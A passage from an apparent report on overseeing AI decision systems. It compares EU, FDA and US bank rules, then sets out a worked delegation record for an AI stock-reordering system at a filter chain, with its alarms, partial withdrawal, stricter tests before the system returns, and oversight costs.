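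| | EU AI Act | FDA change plans | US bank guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must monitor | Provider and user | Manufacturer validates its own updates | The bank (recommended) |
| What starts a review | Suspected risk to health, safety or rights, or a suspected breach | A planned update | Results outside the bank's limits, or changed conditions |
| Who can stop the system | User, provider or national authority | A matter for other rules | A matter for bank policy |
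| What must replace it | Not specified | A matter for other rules | A matter for bank policy |
| What is required before return | A new assessment, but only after a substantial modification | Validation of the updated version | A matter for bank policy |
| Same model, changed problem | Monitoring, but no automatic reassessment | Covered only if the manufacturer updates the device | Monitoring covers it |
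| Status in December 2026 | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | In use, not enforceable | In use, not enforceable |

### A delegation record for stock reordering

An organisation that wants a complete procedure therefore has to write its own. The record below is for the small filter chain whose system makes 50 reordering decisions a day. The last column gives the finding that supports each entry or marks the entry as judgement.

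| Entry | What the chain writes down | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Orders for established filters from approved suppliers, up to 400 per order and at most 10% above the last price. Buyers order new products. | Merchants' overrides raised profit only for growth-stage products in Kesavan and Kushwaha's first experiment. The limits are judgement. |
| Purpose | Low ordering and storage costs for ordinary retail customers | Klarna decided that it had pursued the wrong goal, which a check for drift would have missed. |
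| Assumed conditions | In each shop, daily sales multiplied by delivery days stay below 100. | Arithmetic from the reorder point |
| Alarms | Missing sales data stop orders at once. A rise in errors from 2% towards 8% starts a review, as do overrides that become more accurate than the system. | Kopanitsa linked missing inputs to poor calibration. The rest follows from the CUSUM calculation and the override records. |
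| Reviews without an alarm | Every year, and whenever a supplier, a goal or the AI model changes | The Mayo Clinic learned of new needs by asking users. The yearly interval is judgement. |
| Authority to withdraw | The head of purchasing or a named deputy. Any buyer may pause one product for a day. | Michigan's nurses could complain to a committee that could switch the alerts off. The one-day pause is judgement. |
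| Partial steps | First, a buyer approves the affected orders. Next, the system's order sizes get half weight. Then buyers take over the affected products. | Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy and Dixon's simulations. The sequence is judgement. |
| Fallback | Two buyers and a simple reorder formula, with demand and delivery figures that the buyers can update by hand | A crude rule beat students with a spreadsheet in the ABB experiment. |
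| Practice | Buyers place all orders on one quiet day a month, and work through old sales records every quarter. | Judgement, since no trial has shown that practice without AI preserves skill |
| Return | The system passes a test in the background, beats the fallback and then returns in stages. | Michigan brought back a model that had been poor before the pandemic. The pass mark is judgement. |

The entry on conditions sets one limit for demand and delivery time together, because a shop can run out even when each is within its own limit. A shop that reorders at 100 filters runs out if it sells more than 100 before the delivery arrives. It has enough for sales of 14 a day if delivery takes seven days (98 filters), or for a nine-day delivery if it sells ten a day (90). But if it sells 12 a day and delivery takes nine days, it needs 108. The chain should calculate daily sales only from days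 when the filters were in stock. If the system changes its reorder point, the chain has to change the limit too.

Who should have the authority to withdraw a decision from the AI depends partly on incentives. The Federal Reserve warns of conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. By the same reasoning, the head of purchasing is a poor choice if their bonus depends on how many orders the chain automates.

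### Taking back part of a decision

Partial withdrawal can save money even when full withdrawal doesn't. Suppose a port strike affects imported filters, which account for 10 of the chain's 50 daily orders. As in the break-even example, the system's mistakes cost $2 per order in normal conditions and $12 in changed ones, while a buyer costs $5 per order in either case.

| Response | Cost per day |
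| --- | --- |
| Leave every order to the system | $200 |
| Return every order to buyers | $250 |
| Return only the ten imported orders | $130 |
| Return ten unaffected orders by mistake | $230 |

Full withdrawal is the least efficient response here because buyers would also take over 40 orders that the system still handles well. But partial withdrawal works only if the chain knows which orders the change has affected. If it withdraws the system from the wrong ten, it does worse than if it had done nothing. A supplier or region shared by the recent errors is a good clue. Without such a pattern, full withdrawal may be safer.

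The milder steps suit different faults. Requiring a buyer's approval helps when the buyer has information the system lacks, such as a supplier's new delivery date. Half weight helps when the direction of the error is uncertain, but not when the system and the formula rely on the same outdated sales figures.

Dividing the orders can also cause shortages, as store managers' special orders did in 2020. Buyers who take over imported filters and the system that orders everything else therefore need to have access to each other's open orders.

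### A stricter test for return

The chain needs strong evidence of failure before it withdraws the system, and should then require strong evidence that the system works before bringing it back. If the evidence is weak, the current arrangement continues, as it does between the two thresholds in the break-even model.

To gather that evidence, the chain lets the system propose orders in the background while buyers place the real ones. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and works like the CUSUM alarm in reverse. Each proposal that would have worked multiplies the score by 0.98/0.92, or about 1.065, and each error divides it by four. The system passes when the score reaches 100.

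A system that still made errors in 8% of decisions would have at most a 1% chance of ever passing, however long the test ran. A system back at 2% would need about 135 decisions on average, which is less than three days' work, plus the time until the outcomes are known. Like the CUSUM calculation, this one assumes independent errors, so the chain should also require the test to last at least four weeks and cover several delivery cycles. (The four weeks are judgement.)

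This test alone is too lenient on a mediocre system. A system with a 4% error rate, twice its earlier rate, would usually pass after about 900 decisions. The record therefore also requires the system to beat the fallback over the same weeks. The chain should also run the system on records from before the disruption, a check that Michigan's sepsis model would have failed.

Background tests can't show how many filters the system's larger order would have sold in weeks when the buyer ordered too few and the shelf emptied. The chain can leave those weeks out, but they are probably the difficult ones, so it should report how many it dropped.

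The system then returns in stages, first with a buyer approving each order, then on its own for cheap orders that can be cancelled, and finally on its own for the rest. The chain shouldn't wait until its buyers feel confident in the system again, since trust lagged behind the quality of the advice in Peters and Scharlau's experiment. If the chain retrained the system or the vendor replaced the model, the chain has a new system and should test it on the old cases before the background test begins.

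### Cost, false alarms and systems that still beat people

Frequent review can use up the time that delegation was supposed to save. A buyer who spends two minutes on each order could place all 50 of the day's orders by hand in 100 minutes, which is as long as it takes to check one decision in five. The European Union also cited the burden of oversight, justifying its postponement partly on the grounds that compliance was harder than expected and risked much higher costs.

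The chain can respond by relying mainly on recorded stockouts and surpluses for checking, and by having people review one decision in 20, which takes 25 minutes. It can also afford the monthly practice day, which costs an extra $3 on each of 50 orders, or $1,800 a year, about 3% of the $54,000 that delegation saves. The original shop saves only $36 a year, so it can't justify any of this. It should use the simple formula and check the formula's assumptions when it places an order. Similarly, the Federal Reserve says that for models a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to list them and watch for conditions that would make them material.

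Alarm fatigue is harder to address. If the chain set a separate alarm for each of 100 products, and each gave a false alarm every 200 days on average, staff would get a false alarm about every two days and would probably start to ignore the alarms. Pooling the products into a single alarm avoids this but can hide a failure in one of them. A reasonable compromise is to pool products by supplier, so that the buyer knows whom to call when an alarm goes off. The chain could also drop any alarm that hasn't led to a useful action in a year, but it might then lose an alarm for a rare event, which may be worth keeping even if it doesn't go off for years.

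The most serious objection is that withdrawing a system can do harm if it has got worse but is still better than people. If the system's mistakes now cost $4 per order instead of $2, replacing it with a human buyer who costs $5 per order wastes $50 a day. In medicine, withdrawing the better system could lead to deaths. Article 26's duty to suspend doesn't explicitly require a comparison with the alternative. However, EU product law counts only risks beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose, which leaves some room for one.

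For this reason, most alarms in the record start a review rather than a withdrawal. The review has to compare the system with the fallback, which requires data on both. The practice days supply some of this data. They produce 600 manual orders a year, enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. But these orders come from quiet days, and the buyers would take over in worse conditions, so the estimated error rate may be too low.

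A comparison also takes time, and the system keeps making decisions in the meantime. The chain can wait for the result when it can cancel a bad order the next morning. For a container of perishable goods, it should first require a buyer to approve orders and then make the comparison, even if the system turns out to have been right.
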